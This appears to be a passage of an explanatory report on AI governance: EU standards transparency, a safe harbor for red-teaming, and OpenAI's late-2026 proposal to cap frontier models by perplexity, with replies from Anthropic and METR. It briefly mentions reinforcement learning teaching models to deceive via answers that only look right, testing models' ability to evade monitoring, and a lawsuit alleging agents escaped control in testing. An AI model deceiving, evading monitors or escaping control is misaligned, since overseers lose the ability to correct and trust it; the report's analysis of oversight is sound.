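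On November 25, 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Commission has separately proposed a new standardization regulation with further transparency requirements, which Adach welcomed on behalf of an open-source advocacy group in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026).

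Outside researchers can sometimes test a product without a committee. Australian scientists, for example, could buy cigarettes in a shop, cover the filter holes and publish the result. But an AI researcher who tries to make a model misbehave may be breaking the developer's terms of use and can lose access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith, and that an independent body help decide who qualifies. This would protect work on released models but would not help anyone examine unreleased models or training data, which mattered most in METR's work on Anthropic.

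The EU already funds groups that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standards work, under a 2012 regulation. The consumer group receives an average of about €1.4 million a year and the trade unions about €366,000, for work on standards in every industry, not only AI. All four follow JTC 21. The small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions lead a task group that publishes a newsletter on the committee's work.

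Civil society groups still have no vote, and no automatic place on the international committees where many drafts begin. An expert from one nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. Members from civil society believe they have improved the drafts, but Dornier thought their effect would become clear only after the national bodies had voted.

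They also have to follow the committee's confidentiality rules. Ruth Desmond could cross-examine the peanut butter companies' experts in public, and anyone could read the transcript. A trade unionist on JTC 21 can argue with a Microsoft engineer, but can't say publicly who made a particular argument unless that person agrees or it's recorded in the official minutes, which the public can't read.

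## OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by a prediction score, November–December 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly proposed a new way to measure AI, and the first critics replied the same day. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that rival developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, and agree on limits that depend partly on it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called in September for developers to slow down together but, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out, had left open how to measure their speed.

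### How the score works

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures only the results of this stage. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks such as writing code and rewards the answers that score well.

To calculate it, an evaluator takes text the model hasn't seen and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

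loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If each word is one token and the model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.2, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61. Their average, 0.84, is the loss. The perplexity is about 2.3, which means that, on average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the loss, but a limit could use either measure because a lower loss always means a lower perplexity.

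### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), so the company did not invent the measure to suit the proposal. From GPT-3.5 on, it has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. OpenAI researchers quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of online notes about that model, had already called the company's codebase their best test of this kind.

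KIberblick lists some of the losses and the abilities Pachocki connects with them. The third column below is calculated from the loss and gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
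| a newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| the next window | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in that last window, but does not know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Pachocki chose the window by extrapolating from recent progress. It happens to lie where a model assigns the correct token a probability of about 50%, but nothing special has to happen at that point.

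The most striking evidence is an anecdote. Soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks AI could make a similar run of discoveries in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that methods for monitoring models would keep up.

The evidence for a general link between prediction and ability is stronger than the evidence for the particular window. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The newer models had also been through much more reinforcement learning than GPT-3.5, so better prediction may not fully explain their mathematical ability. KIberblick also mentions a January preprint by Google DeepMind researchers showing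 that a model with lower perplexity is not necessarily better.

Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Different companies' scores are not directly comparable, and a score doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, and near that floor a small improvement might correspond to a large gain in ability.

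Even so, there is a good case for tracking loss. Models soon score too high on most benchmarks for the results to be useful, whereas OpenAI has used the same kind of loss test for years. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of training compute misses. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most advanced, with less than 10^26 operations (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). California, New York and Illinois call a model a frontier model above that number.

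### A limit without a number

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to reach a concrete milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then set the next limit.

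Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay supporting the idea. The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026) reports that they proposed a series of evolving limits, with developers having to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

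News accounts of the essay give no figure for the first limit. According to the Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman do not name an outside verifier or a government overseer. As things stand, each company would calculate its own score on its own code. Nobody has said who would decide when the safety milestone had been reached, or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

The milestone may be harder to define than the score. In a comment on a LessWrong post about the proposal, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that even if it were safe to resume, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that. A company that stopped at an exact loss could still restart based on a vague judgment about its monitoring.

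### Why the number depends on the tokens

The formula divides by the number of tokens, and each developer splits text into tokens in its own way. Two labs that test their models on the same 1,000 characters may therefore divide by different numbers.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.200 |
| Lab B | 320 | 0.65 | 208 | 0.208 |
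| Lab A with larger tokens | 200 | 1.00 | 200 | 0.200 |

The total is the fair comparison, because it reflects the probability each model gave to the whole passage. Lab A's total is 200 and Lab B's is 208, so Lab A predicts the text better. But Lab B has the lower loss per token because it spreads its total over more tokens. Under a cap of 0.70 per token, Lab B would have to stop while Lab A could continue. If Lab A then switched to larger tokens, its loss per token would rise to 1.00 and it would seem even further from the cap, although its predictions were no worse.

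In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing scores per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed cap. OpenAI employees answered the same day that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens was easy. Both replies are correct, and dividing by characters instead of tokens would make most of the adjustment. Still, Davidmanheim reasonably complained that rivals should not have to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

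Token size may also affect OpenAI's own record. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it split text into tokens from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the new tokens were larger on this code, the later models would look worse than they were, making OpenAI's progress after GPT-4 look too slow.

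A limit on how fast the score may fall would be biased against Lab A. Suppose both labs cut their total loss by 10 percent in a year. Lab A's score falls by 0.08 per token, from 0.80 to 0.72, while Lab B's falls by 0.065. A rule that allowed a fall of only 0.07 a year would stop Lab A, which the cap had let through.

Measuring per character corrects for differences in tokens, but the score still depends on the text chosen. Repetitive code is easier to predict than original code, so scores from two companies' codebases are not comparable. A shared text would solve this, but someone would have to keep it secret, because a public text could end up in the training data. The choice of text could also favor one company, since a model trained mostly on code should do better on code than on legal documents.

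### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and published Anthropic's loss curve. The curve comes from Anthropic's code, so readers can compare its shape, but not its height, with OpenAI's curve.

Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The evidence combines OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures.

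| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

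Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, and had called for "other measurements" as well. Kaplan's figures show how large those missed gains can be. They are a strong argument against a cap based on loss alone, but not against using loss as one of several measures.

The second objection is that developers could cheat. Developers try to raise a model's benchmark scores when they want to advertise it, but a developer approaching a cap would want its model's loss to look worse. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that a developer could do this very easily by adjusting the training or the test format, without making the model less capable. Filter holes similarly distorted cigarettes' tar readings. Stein-Perlman made the same objection. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate, though he agreed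 that a company could deliberately spoil its score on a particular dataset.

Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. For example, a model can learn to deceive if a task rewards it for an answer that only looks right. This is a good reason to worry about a badly designed cap. But developers already have strong commercial reasons to use reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much a cap would increase its use.

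Research would continue during a pause in pretraining. Lorica notes Anthropic's point in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that developers could use the time to find better ways to train models. They might then make a larger jump once the limit rose. Stein-Perlman would limit compute instead, or require a delay before companies use new models.

Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. O'Shei's *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026) argues that a prediction score can't show what an AI agent will do once it has access to other software. Testing whether a model can evade monitoring partly answers that criticism. But the three new measures need definitions too.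 METR had trouble deciding whether Anthropic's progress had doubled, which suggests that it will be especially hard to agree on how to measure AI's effect on the speed of research.

### Whether the score is falling faster

Two days after Pachocki published OpenAI's data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They fitted two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits give a speedup of about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

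How soon a limit would matter depends on how fast the score falls. Going from 0.76 to 0.70, the edge of Pachocki's window, would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The faster rate may not last. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. Anthropic's curve fits this explanation fairly well. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was due to a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

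The capability indexes kept by Epoch and METR show no matching acceleration in 2026. In a lightly reviewed note on December 5, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis that might explain this. Models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when they write out their reasoning, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. If the hypothesis is right, changes in loss have not tracked changes in capability in either of two periods. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became far more capable with little change in loss, and in 2026 loss fell quickly without any break in the capability trend. Pachocki could reply that benchmarks are slow to reflect new abilities such as solving open mathematical problems.

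### Which company each version would favor

OpenAI would have to obey the limits it proposed, so its choice of a prediction score as the measure deserves suspicion. The effect on rivals depends on details OpenAI has not settled.

| Version of the limit | Company it would probably favor |
|---|---|
| Loss per token, with no correction | OpenAI over Anthropic, because its tokens are larger |
| Loss per character on one shared text | unknown, since both have published scores only on their own code |
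| Any cap on pretraining alone | whichever company gains most from reinforcement learning, which is unknown |
| Present pace compared with the company's own past pace | Anthropic, because OpenAI's pace has changed more |
| Epoch's capability index | neither by much, since their best models have scored within a few points of each other |

The level of the cap could matter more than any of this. A cap at 0.70 on OpenAI's scale would leave the company room to improve on its model's score of 0.76. Developers with weaker models could use the time to catch up, so the proposal doesn't look like the barriers against newcomers that Stigler described. But a company worried about being overtaken also gains if its closest rivals promise to stop.

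The timing gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's motives. On November 16, six days before Pachocki's essay, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. OpenAI had good reason to want to look cautious. But its September pause came before the suit, and Stanciuc reports that Altman and Pachocki had voiced similar concerns earlier.

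Kaplan's position also needs scrutiny because Anthropic competes with OpenAI, could lose from an uncorrected score, and based its main argument on an index it calculates itself. But Anthropic has already told investors that it met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, so a limit on that acceleration might restrict Anthropic first.

The main difference from the tobacco case is that OpenAI published its figures, while the most revealing tobacco documents became public only through lawsuits. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. Kaplan used the figures twelve days later to show that a cap on loss alone would have stopped the wrong model. Ajeya Cotra, who had helped analyze the data for METR, welcomed the publication and called perplexity "a natural metric to track".

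Readers can check the arguments but not the measurements, because the test text is OpenAI's private code. Nobody outside the company can recalculate a score or find out whether a change in the test affected the curve. Altman has linked the proposal to the White House Accords, under which AI companies agreed to develop safety standards. If the companies adopt the proposal as a standard, an outside evaluator would need access to the models and the test text to confirm that a company had stopped where it promised.
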